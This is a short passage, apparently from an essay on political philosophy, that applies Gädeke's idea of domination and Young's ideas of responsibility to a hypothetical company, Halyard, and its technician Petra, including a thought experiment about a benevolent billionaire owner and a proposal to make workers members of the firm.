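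On this view, the judges who enforce Halyard's contracts and the officials who keep it on the register would have some responsibility. So would Petra, who might be expected to join a union or contest the agents' decisions. She need not be to blame for anything, because Gädeke separates political responsibility from moral responsibility for what people do within such a structure. A programmer in another country who has never dealt with companies like Halyard would be a bystander. Young's guides don't separate participants from bystanders so clearly, since someone can have the power to help without having played any part in the problem.

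Gädeke also warns that people who fight domination can reproduce it in the name of justice. Suppose a kind billionaire persuades the legislature to let him take over Halyard, and he doubles everyone's pay. Petra now has more money and a person she can sue, but he can reverse her raise whenever he likes. Making the three hundred technicians members of Halyard would be better. They could then decide what to do with the 40 hours, which is roughly what the Knights of Labor wanted. Halyard would still have to compete with companies that spend every spare dollar on chips, so the technicians might also need a law that taxed or limited that spending.
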